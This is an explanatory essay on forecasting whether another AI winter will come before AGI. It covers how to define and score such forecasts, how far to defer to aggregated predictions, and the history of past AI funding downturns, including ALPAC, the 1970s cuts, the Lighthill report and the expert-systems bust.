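# Forecasting another AI winter before AGI, and deciding how far to defer to aggregated predictions

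## The question and the two judgements it calls for

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, although according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the first never happened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that at least matches humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The chance of another winter before AGI affects any estimate of when AGI will arrive, because a winter would take money and people out of the field. Such a winter is hard to forecast because there are few precedents and people disagree about what would count as one.

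In November 2020, a writer posted a list of questions about AI on an online forum and invited readers to put a probability on each. One question was whether there would be another AI winter, "a period commonly referred to as such", before AGI. The answer would depend on what people called the period, for example whether encyclopedias came to list a third winter. In the comments, one reader put the probability of an existential catastrophe before AGI (humanity's extinction, or the destruction of its long-term potential) at 1% and the probability of another winter at 70%. The reader added that they would probably defer to a better aggregate, meaning a single forecast computed from many people's, on the winter question, but did not say the same about the 1%.

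That remark contains two judgements. The first is the reader's estimate, from their own evidence, of 70%. The second is how much a crowd's estimate should change it. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Someone who knows the funding history of AI thoroughly may still cling to 70% when a hundred well-informed forecasters say 20%, while a novice may adopt the forecasters' 20% without noticing that they were answering a different question.

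The reader's word "better" also matters. The forum's voting tool already showed who had chosen which range, and the reader said they had tried not to move too far towards those votes. They were willing to defer to a different crowd if it was more likely to be right.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI winter" dates from a boom in AI. When the American Association for Artificial Intelligence met in Austin, Texas, in 1984, companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had a new Strategic Computing programme. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the meeting that discussed whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing collapses, Japan's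 Fifth Generation computer project goes nowhere, every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything connected with AI. He said that "some" already called this condition the AI Winter, so he did not coin the term, and it is not known who did.

Later accounts tell it differently. *AI Winter* (2021), an entry in Klein and Frana's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the phrase to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, and an archived online article, also titled *AI winter*, attributes the warning to them. Other retellings pair Schank with John McDermott. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky was not, and his name comes up only when Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* mentions a seminar at which Minsky and Schank had appeared earlier that week.

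John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who was also there, argued the other side. He considered four kinds of false expectation: about the tasks AI systems could perform, the training their builders would need, the share of projects that would succeed, and the mistakes a finished system would make. He could not see why disappointment in any of these would make funders withdraw. He expected them to become better informed and continue funding.

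The retellings also associate the panel with a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. The 2021 encyclopedia entry attributes this sequence to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher. The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published contains no such sequence. Schank described a different one, which left out the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that large firms would staff their AI groups with people who had barely worked in the field. The groups would produce less than the firms had hoped, and company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, where business opinion carried weight. Forecasters looking for early signs of a winter would watch the mood among researchers if they follow Crevier, or what corporate buyers get for their money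 if they follow Schank.

The panellists also made forecasts, all in words rather than numbers. Drew McDermott thought neither his worst case nor a milder version of it was very likely. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State suggested there might be an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but steady government money. When someone in the audience recalled the cuts to speech-understanding research in the 1970s, he said there was no chance of a repeat. The downturn came within a few years, and *AI winter* lists the 1988 cancellation of new AI spending under Strategic Computing as one of its events. McDermott's error is hard to measure because "not very likely" could mean 5% or 30%.

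### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast replaces such phrases with a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. Calibration is a property of a whole body of forecasts, but the winter question will resolve at most once. Either answer is compatible with a well-calibrated 70%, so the outcome alone can't show whether the reader of 2020 chose a good number. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

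The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. The 70% forecast of another winter would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the winter comes before AGI and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if AGI comes first. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If Drew McDermott had meant 30% by his phrase, he would have scored 0.49 when the downturn came, or about 0.90 if he had meant 5%. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores 1, the worst possible.

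Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and no choice of q can reduce it. The second is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the one you believe, and it is zero only when q equals p. A person who believes 70% but says 50% to avoid standing out from a crowd should therefore expect a worse score, 0.25 instead of 0.21. Genuine deference is different because the forecaster treats the crowd's number as evidence and changes p itself.

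### Odds and log-odds

Probabilities are awkward to adjust because a change of four percentage points means something different at 50% than at 1%. The difference is visible in the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, and equal steps up or down represent equally strong evidence.

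| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Probability after the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 33.3% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 82.4% |

The last column gives the effect of one piece of evidence. Suppose a wave of cancelled data-centre orders is twice as probable if a winter is coming as if none is. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, news of the cancellations doubles the odds, which adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the log-odds. This addition is the same for every forecaster, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. The forecaster at 20% moves up by 13 points and the one at 1% by a single point.

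The scale also affects where the midpoint between a personal forecast and a crowd's falls. Between a personal 70% and a crowd's 20%, the midpoint is 45% in percentages and 43% in log-odds, so the choice makes little difference. Between 1% and 20%, the midpoints are 10.5% and 4.8%. If the reader of 2020 had also been willing to defer on existential catastrophe, the method of averaging would have mattered much more there than it does for the AI winter.

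### Aggregates

An aggregate can be a median, a mean or a market price. If five forecasters give another winter probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, is 20%. The ordinary mean is 29%, because the one high answer raises it, and averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 23%. In a prediction market, the five would trade a contract that pays one dollar if the winter comes, and its price, perhaps 25 cents, would serve as their joint probability. The aggregate therefore depends on how someone chose to combine the answers. Averages are often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in them, for reasons that depend on how independent the forecasters' errors are.

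### Two forecasts in one head

Forecasters who discuss deference have settled on two terms. An independent impression is the probability a person reaches before taking account of what others believe, and an all-things-considered forecast is the one they hold afterwards. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, traces the distinction to 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained in a blog comment that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney responded with a post asking for suggestions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the name now in use. Others reached the same idea separately, including Gregory Lewis, who in 2017 distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

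A forecaster's independent impression can include other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold an opinion. If an analyst argues that AI companies are borrowing too much, and the forecaster checks the accounts and agrees, the argument belongs in the independent impression. If the forecaster learns only that the analyst gives a winter a 60% chance, that figure can be used only in the all-things-considered forecast.

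In practice the distinction is not sharp. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people keep impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves separate from beliefs that drew on other people's impressions. According to the EA Forum entry, Robin Hanson welcomed the proposal but pointed out that evidence can be more or less indirect. A fact that someone looked up in an encyclopedia yesterday rests on another person's word, and so does one they dimly remember looking up years ago. His worry applies with some force to AI winters, which most forecasters know only from secondary accounts. Anyone who read the two articles that name Minsky might have counted them as independent evidence of what happened in Austin, but both may well go back to a single account, and the transcript contradicts them. A forecaster's own impression of the winter question is therefore independent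 only to a degree, and it improves as they replace hearsay with sources they have read.

It still helps to keep an independent impression separate from an all-things-considered forecast, because mixing them distorts the information people share. Suppose one forecaster privately puts another winter at 30% and a second at 70%, and each averages their own view with whatever they hear. If both announce their private numbers, both arrive at 50%. If the first speaks and the second replies with an already averaged 50%, the first averages again and ends at 40%, having counted their own opinion twice. In a group of hundreds, a few early answers can sway all the rest. Forecasters can avoid this by saying which number they are giving, and by sharing the independent impression in a discussion or poll and the all-things-considered forecast when a decision depends on it.

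By that standard the reader of 2020 did well. They gave a number that relied little on other people's and said in which direction they were open to persuasion. But they could not name the better aggregate, and finding one requires checking that it forecasts the same event. Their 70% was for a period that people commonly call an AI winter. A crowd that gives 20% to a halving of investment in AI has not contradicted them, since people might not call a halving an AI winter, or might use the term after a smaller fall.

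## Fixing what counts as an AI winter and what counts as AGI

*Another AI winter*, a 2019 post, forecast whether AI would decline over the next five years or so. It gave 10% to a clear yes, 40% to a clear no, and 50% to an ambiguous answer. This forecast could support a single probability anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how the ambiguous cases were counted. Defining a winter in advance settles how to count them. Forecasters have tried defining one by what people call the period, by AI funding, by an index of several measures, or by the amount of research.

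### What people call the period

The November 2020 question counted a period as an AI winter if reference works call it one. This test follows ordinary usage, so unusual figures in a few companies' accounts cannot count as a winter that nobody noticed. It also needs no data beyond the reference works themselves.

But reference works change. An archived copy of the online article *AI Winter* from January 2021 dates the second winter to 1987–1993, and by 2026 the article gave its end as 2000. Historians also dispute whether the label fits. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects the 1970s winter, pointing out that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The 1970s would still count as a winter under a forecasting question about the label, because most accounts treat them as one.

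People can also start calling a period an AI winter years after funding is cut. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to journalists, cites the computer scientist James Hendler, who listed a cut in US government funding during the 1970s among the causes of the 1980s winter. Someone who dated that winter by budgets might therefore have put its start about ten years earlier than someone who dated it by use of the term. Relying on the term is also a problem for a question that ends with AGI, because writers usually settle on a name for a period after it is well under way, and AGI could arrive before they do.

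### How much money goes in

In March 2023 a researcher in AI governance gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. The researcher thought a winter required a fall in funding as well as in interest. Anyone with the right data can check whether the 50% threshold has been met.

A commenter objected that the end of the dot-com boom would probably have met the same test, although nobody calls the years after 2002 an internet winter, because internet use kept growing. The commenter gave a halving of AI investment a probability of more than 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" of steady funding, slower advances and less excitement was more likely than a winter. The researcher conceded that the definition was permissive, and had chosen it deliberately to be generous to an opponent who expected a winter.

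That choice makes sense for someone arguing that a winter is unlikely. If every real winter involves a halving of investment, and a halving has a 5% chance, then a real winter has at most a 5% chance. But we can infer little about the chance of a real winter from the commenter's 30% for a halving, because the commenter expected many halvings not to be real winters.

The definition also leaves open whose investment counts, whether to adjust for inflation, and whether the fall has to happen within a year. In 2022 and 2023, whether the definition was met depended on these choices. Share prices are a separate matter, since a company's shares can lose half their value while it goes on spending.

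### Combining several measures

Using an index avoids relying on one data series. Anthony (2018) used one for a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. The question, which opened in June 2018 and drew 79 forecasters, was what the value of an "AI winter index" would be at the end of 2021. The community's forecast was −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5.

A value of −0.5 could mean that AI had shrunk, if the index treats growth as positive, or that AI had moved away from a winter, if it treats wintry conditions as positive. The second reading fits the period much better, because private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, from $46 billion to $96.5 billion, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), Stanford University's yearly statistical survey. If that reading is right, the crowd expected better conditions than the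 index recorded. It missed by 0.132, and whether that is small depends on the index's scale. To turn the value into a yes or no, someone still has to decide how high the index must go to count as a winter.

An index can also mislead because of the measures it includes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes another Stanford index, meant for comparing countries. It includes papers, citations, four kinds of investment, the concentration of AI talent, the number of AI laws passed and how often legislators mention AI. Passing several laws that restrict AI would raise a country's score on the legislative measures, which would partly offset the drop in its investment score if investors left because of those laws. This may not matter much for comparing countries, but an index meant to detect an AI winter should not rise because of events that might cause one.

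### Counting research and attention

Papers are easy to count, and crowds have sometimes forecast their number well. In 2020 the mean forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) site was that researchers would post 10,793 AI papers to arXiv, an open archive, between July and September. They posted 10,808. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only two of 16 numerical questions about AI progress had answers inside the range to which the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance, when about eight should have. Both were about numbers of papers.

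These counts are predictable because they follow a steady trend, but a measure that rarely departs from its trend may be slow to show a winter. The number of papers can also fall because companies stop publishing, even if their research continues. For that reason, the RAND Forecasting Initiative ran another question in 2020 that used job advertisements for research posts as a proxy for research activity.

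Conference attendance has already caused one false alarm about an AI winter. InfoQ (2022) reported that Teemu Roos, a professor of AI in Helsinki, asked whether a winter was looming after he noticed that some of the curves in Stanford's report for 2022 had turned down, especially those for conferences. The same report showed that investment had doubled. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) advises caution with attendance figures because many conferences moved partly or wholly online, where audiences are often larger and harder to count.

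Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that an audience forecast whether DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would lose 20% of its employees within a year. One reader of *Another AI winter* pointed out that DeepMind might shrink because it cut applied work to concentrate on research, which would be poor evidence of a winter. Another replied that giving up on applications and going back to basic research is what a winter usually looks like.

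Press coverage comes closer to measuring interest itself. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measured the share of news articles that discussed AI in each year from 1986 to 2016. The share fell from 1987, as the usual dates suggest, but it reached its lowest point in 1995, two years after the winter's end date in the 2021 copy of the encyclopedia article.

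### The fall in investment in 2022 and 2023

Definitions of an AI winter based on investment can give different answers depending on which edition of the data is used. According to the 2023 edition of the AI Index, private investment in AI fell by 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion, the first annual fall in a decade. That implies investment of about $125 billion in 2021, well above the $96.5 billion in the 2022 edition. Comparing the figures as first printed gives a fall of only 5%. The 2024 edition has a second, smaller fall in 2023, to about $96 billion, which is higher than $91.9 billion because the compilers had revised the earlier years upwards.

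Private investment leaves out mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The 2023 edition reports that total corporate investment, which includes them, fell by roughly a third in 2022, and the 2024 edition reports a further fall of about 20% in 2023. The total therefore fell by about 46% in two years. US consumer prices rose by about 12% over the same period, so the fall in constant dollars was about half.

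| Definition | What happened in 2022–23 | Was it a winter? |
|---|---|---|
| People call it a winter | Reference works describe a boom from about 2012 onwards | No |
| Private investment halves | It fell by about 30% from its 2021 peak | No |
| Total corporate investment halves | It fell by about 46%, or about half after inflation | Borderline |
| A composite index falls | Investment fell while the number of papers grew | Depends on the weights |
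| Conference attendance falls | It dropped in 2022 as meetings in person resumed | Yes |
| The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills falls | In the US it went from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023 | Yes, if a fifth is enough |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of this fall in investment, and public interest in AI rose sharply. Few people would want a definition that counts those two years as a winter, but a 50% threshold nearly does if it covers all corporate investment and adjusts for inflation. The researcher who published the definition in March 2023, while investment was still falling, was right to call it permissive.

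### What counts as AGI

The meaning of "AGI" is just as open to interpretation as that of "AI winter". The November 2020 list required AGI to match "any human's ability" at cognitive work. Read literally, that includes the best specialist in each field, so a system only as good as an average lawyer would not meet the standard for law.

Two much-watched Metaculus questions on the subject each use a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. It must also answer 90% of a set of questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour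 Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on a wide range of exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions. The model car test requires a robot, which the 2020 definition does not. The list is otherwise narrower than that definition, because a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most office jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, set a more demanding standard for its panel in 2026. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the date depends on when most of the panel agree that AGI exists. One question in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament relied instead on the judgement of a single person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

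Lists of tests can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI, though they appear more objective than panels. Dillon found Metaculus questions where performance had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried, and one where developers had met the technical requirement but had not submitted the result to a journal, as the rules required. A company with a very capable system has little reason to enter it for a Turing test or teach it an Atari game from 1984. A panel can allow for such problems, but its members may disagree or change their standards. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, set out to collect every question about AGI on Metaculus and the prediction markets, and anyone comparing the answers has to check the definition each question uses.

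### Why a stricter definition makes a winter first more likely

If every system that meets a strict definition of AGI also meets a looser one, then any winter that comes before loosely defined AGI also comes before strictly defined AGI. Other winters may fall between the two. The stricter definition therefore cannot make "winter first" less likely, and will usually make it more likely.

The size of the effect depends on how many years the definition adds. In October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the stronger kind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a winter has a 3% chance of beginning in any year in which one has not already begun. (This yearly chance is the hazard rate.) The probability that at least one begins within n years is

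1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ.

Over the six years to 2028 that is 17%, and over the 18 years to 2040 it is 42%. Two forecasters who agreed entirely about investors could therefore differ by 25 percentage points because they had different end dates in mind. This might also explain part of the gap between a crowd's 20% and a reader's 70%.

This calculation assumes a fixed arrival date and the same risk of a winter every year. But a system that passes the weaker tests might earn enough to keep investors interested, making a winter less likely in later years, or attract so much borrowed money that a winter becomes more likely. The forecast dates also account for a possible winter, since someone who expects one will expect AGI later. These objections affect the size of the difference but not its direction.

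### A model question

The following wording tries to deal with the problems above.

> **Will an AI winter begin before AGI exists?** An AI winter begins if worldwide corporate investment in AI stays at least 50% below its previous peak for two calendar years in a row. The peak is the highest annual total since 2025, and the winter dates from the first of the two years. Corporate investment means private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, as the latest edition of Stanford's AI Index reports them, in constant US dollars. The fall does not count if, in either year, the four listed companies that spend most on data centres have a higher combined capital expenditure, in constant dollars, than the top four had in the peak year. AGI exists once a majority of a five-member council agrees that a single AI system at least matches experienced professionals at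 almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Physical tasks do not count. The question's author names the council's members at the start, and they appoint their own successors. If the AI Index is discontinued, the council chooses the nearest equivalent. The window runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2100. The question resolves Yes if a winter begins in an earlier calendar year than AGI. It resolves No if AGI comes first, if both come in the same year, or if neither comes by the end of the window. A deliberate pause in AI development counts as a winter only if investment falls as described.

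The two-year rule keeps a brief fall in investment, like the one in 2022 and 2023, from counting as a winter. In 2023, corporate investment in constant dollars was near half its peak, but it grew by about a quarter in 2024, so the question would have resolved No under this wording. The total includes public offerings because private investment could halve if a large AI company sold shares to the public and no longer needed as much private money. The rule about capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, covers money that a count of deals misses because companies spend it on themselves.

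The council is adapted from *Long list of AI questions*, which suggested a "resolution council" for questions that need a subjective judgement. It also guards against neglect, since a question that might stay open for 74 years should not depend on one person to resolve it. When Dillon published his study, the person who wrote many of the overdue Metaculus questions on AI promised to settle up to 40 of them within weeks. Eighteen months later they had not done so.

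The sentence on deliberate pauses matters more than it may seem to. *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, stood at 24%. It defined a winter as significant action to halt AI development, together with an apparent pause of at least 12 months in the growth of AI capabilities. It did not require investment to fall, so anyone using the 24% as a forecast for the model question would be counting government bans and agreements between laboratories that left investment unchanged.

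Treating "neither by 2100" as a No ensures that the question gets an answer, and it barely changes the forecast. At the same illustrative 3% a year, the chance of no winter in 74 years is about 10%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI roughly a 75% chance by 2100. If winters and AGI were independent, the chance of neither would be about 3%. Cancelling the question in that case, instead of answering No, would raise a forecast of 40% to only 41%.

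The wording does not resolve the dot-com objection. A two-year slump in investment would count as a winter even if people were using AI more than ever, and a long decline of 40% would not, even if newspapers called it one.

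## Going through the past AI winters

The usual dates for the two AI winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, include at least six occasions when someone stopped paying for AI. Some funders and customers had lost faith in it, while others were obeying a new law or had found cheaper computers. It helps to consider each occasion separately, because a cause that no longer exists should not raise the probability of another winter.

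### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English, and newspapers wrote about a "robot brain". It translated 49 sentences that the organisers had chosen beforehand, using a vocabulary of 250 words. US military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, so they paid for a decade of research in the hope of a general translator.

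By 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA were worried about the lack of progress in machine translation, so they sponsored a panel of seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to investigate. In November 1966 the panel reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. By then the government had spent about $20 million. The panel did recommend funding tools to help human translators and basic research on language, but American funding for machine translation dried up.

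The historian Hutchins's estimates of how long substantial US funding for machine translation stopped differ by a factor of two. His *ALPAC* (1996) gives "some twenty years", *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* gives more than a decade, and *Machine Translation* gives about a decade. The estimates may differ partly because of whether the gap ended when some research resumed or when budgets returned to their old scale. In the meantime, researchers worked on translators' tools and on systems that needed a person's help. They did so discreetly because an interest in machine translation was for years, in Hutchins's words, "something to keep quiet about".

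Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, places the ALPAC report in the run-up to the first AI winter. But the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford had generous funding throughout the 1960s. The slump was confined to machine translation, much as a later one was confined to self-driving cars, so a forecaster who counts the first as an AI winter ought to count the second too.

### The cuts of the 1970s

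In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Most of the money for building such machines came from DARPA, then called ARPA. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave most of that money to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review and without asking for particular results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, sent large sums there, and later returned to work on a project he had funded.

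Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many politicians feared the military had too much power over university research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required defence research money to serve a military mission, and in 1973 Congress explicitly barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. Its managers began to ask AI researchers for useful military technology within a few years, and by 1974 researchers found money hard to get.

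Nobody seems to know how much the agency cut in total. The figure people repeat comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, who recalled that officials wanted to teach some laboratories a lesson by reducing contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". Moravec blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised too much in one proposal, felt unable to promise less in the next, and so promised more.

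Speech recognition is the best-known case. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build systems that understood speech, hoping for one that would respond to a pilot's voice commands. The team at Carnegie Mellon University produced a system that recognised spoken English only when the words came in particular orders. In the usual retelling, DARPA felt cheated and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Yet three teams, including Carnegie Mellon's, demonstrated finished systems in 1976, when the five years were up. Either the cancellation affected only part of the work, or the retelling oversimplifies and the programme ended on schedule, after which DARPA chose not to follow it up.

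Meanwhile, IBM was funding its own speech research to find a new use for its mainframe computers. Its researchers dropped hand-written rules about language and used large amounts of text to estimate which words were likely to follow others. By 1984, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, they could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, similar methods ran on home computers. IBM did not call this work AI, and someone who tracked only DARPA's budget would have missed the research that solved the agency's speech recognition problem.

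In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to report on AI research. In his 1973 report, he approved of industrial automation and of research on how the brain works, but opposed funding the attempt to join them in a science of machine intelligence. He objected partly because of combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with problem size that methods that work on toy examples fail on real ones. John McCarthy of Stanford replied that AI researchers had known about this from the beginning.

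According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Popular accounts usually omit this motive and blame the report for destroying British AI research outside a few universities, such as Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. If the council did want to cut funding before it had the criticism, forecasters who wait for a similar report as an early warning may see it only after the decision to cut has been made. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme.

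### The dispute over the first winter

Thomas Haigh, who rejects the idea of a 1970s AI winter, doubts that an attack on one British laboratory could have caused an international collapse. His stronger argument is that the number of people interested in AI was growing. Membership of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) doubled between 1969 and 1973 and nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

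Haigh's other series comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, which historians usually describe as a golden age, then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. The series does not count research publications, and Haigh only suspects that the numbers of papers, students and conference visitors would show the same growth.

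He also suggests that so many people remember a winter because the cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Galanos (2023) has a different objection to histories of summers and winters, which is that they separate AI from the internet applications it developed alongside.

The usual account may still be partly right, because Haigh has no figures for funding. A cut by an agency that paid for more than half of the world's AI research would have been serious even if the number of enthusiasts tripled. If the agency provided, say, 60% of all funding, halving its AI budget would have reduced the total by 30% unless other funders made up the difference. To halve the total, it would have had to cut its AI budget by five-sixths. Either cut is possible, since the main evidence is Moravec's anecdote.

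The membership figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Communications of the ACM reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 a decade later, an increase of about 20% a year. The AI group grew by about 23% a year between 1973 and 1978, so much of its growth may reflect more people entering computing, though that doesn't explain why the ACM itself grew so slowly. Several books attacked AI, and each raised the phrase count as much as a book that praised it.

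Both sides could be right about what they measure, because a few rich laboratories probably lost a good deal of money while the field around them grew. A forecaster whose definition requires both funding and interest to fall should exclude the 1970s. The decade also could not have qualified under the model question, which is about corporate investment, because the money that disappeared was public.

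### The expert systems bust

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, calls it the real one and describes a two-decade slump.

The second AI winter followed a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, their leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a capable professional. The boom's most famous success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into instructions for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but another widely repeated estimate is $40 million over six years. Outsiders could therefore be wrong by a factor of six about the benefits of even this well-known system.

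Companies and governments both funded AI. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Japan had set aside $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, and by 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

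The withdrawal began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were expensive workstations, sold by several companies, that efficiently ran Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others caught up at a much lower price, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. The collapse hurt investors, but customers who switched to Sun workstations could keep using the same AI software. A fall in sales of AI hardware is therefore ambiguous evidence of a winter.

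In the same year, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding heavily. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up on the autonomous land vehicle meant to show what its Strategic Computing programme could do, and turned to supercomputers. Pressure on the federal budget contributed. The programme's speech projects had gone well, though.

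Corporate customers were slower to leave, and their reasons had more to do with the technology. Expert systems gave unreliable answers to cases their rules didn't cover, could not learn, and needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new experts, at wages the boom had driven up. Senator adds that the programs often handled only a small part of a job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for example, so automating it did little to make doctors more productive.

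Roger Schank was right in 1984 to worry about disappointed corporate buyers, but wrong about how the news would reach the government, since DARPA's own manager made the cuts before most companies had given up. The Fifth Generation project cannot have started the decline either, because it ended in June 1992, with many of its goals unmet, five years after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

A count of bankruptcies would have been a very late indicator of this winter, because some of the companies took a long time to fail. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, sought bankruptcy protection in 1993. Senator lists four main sellers of expert system software. Other firms bought two of them in the late 1990s, a third stopped operating sometime between 2007 and 2010, and the fourth sold its assets in 2019.

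### How deep it went and how long it lasted

Neither Haigh nor Senator gives a yearly total for AI funding in these years, so their accounts can't be used to check whether it halved. The best evidence of the decline's size is conference attendance. Attendance at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. The study gives no source for the two figures, but Haigh's research supports the direction and the date of the peak. He reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986.

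The end of the winter is much harder to date. The study of news articles found that press coverage was lowest in 1995. Combined conference attendance was lowest in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English texts less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining. The winter lasted about six years by the earliest end date in the reference works, or roughly 25 if it ended only when conference attendance returned to its 1986 level.

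Some of this decline reflected AI work continuing under other names. By the time attendance recovered, AI researchers had spread over about a dozen specialised conferences. One of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the AAAI meeting. Its attendees preferred to call their field machine learning. Companies also kept using rule-based programs but called them "business logic".

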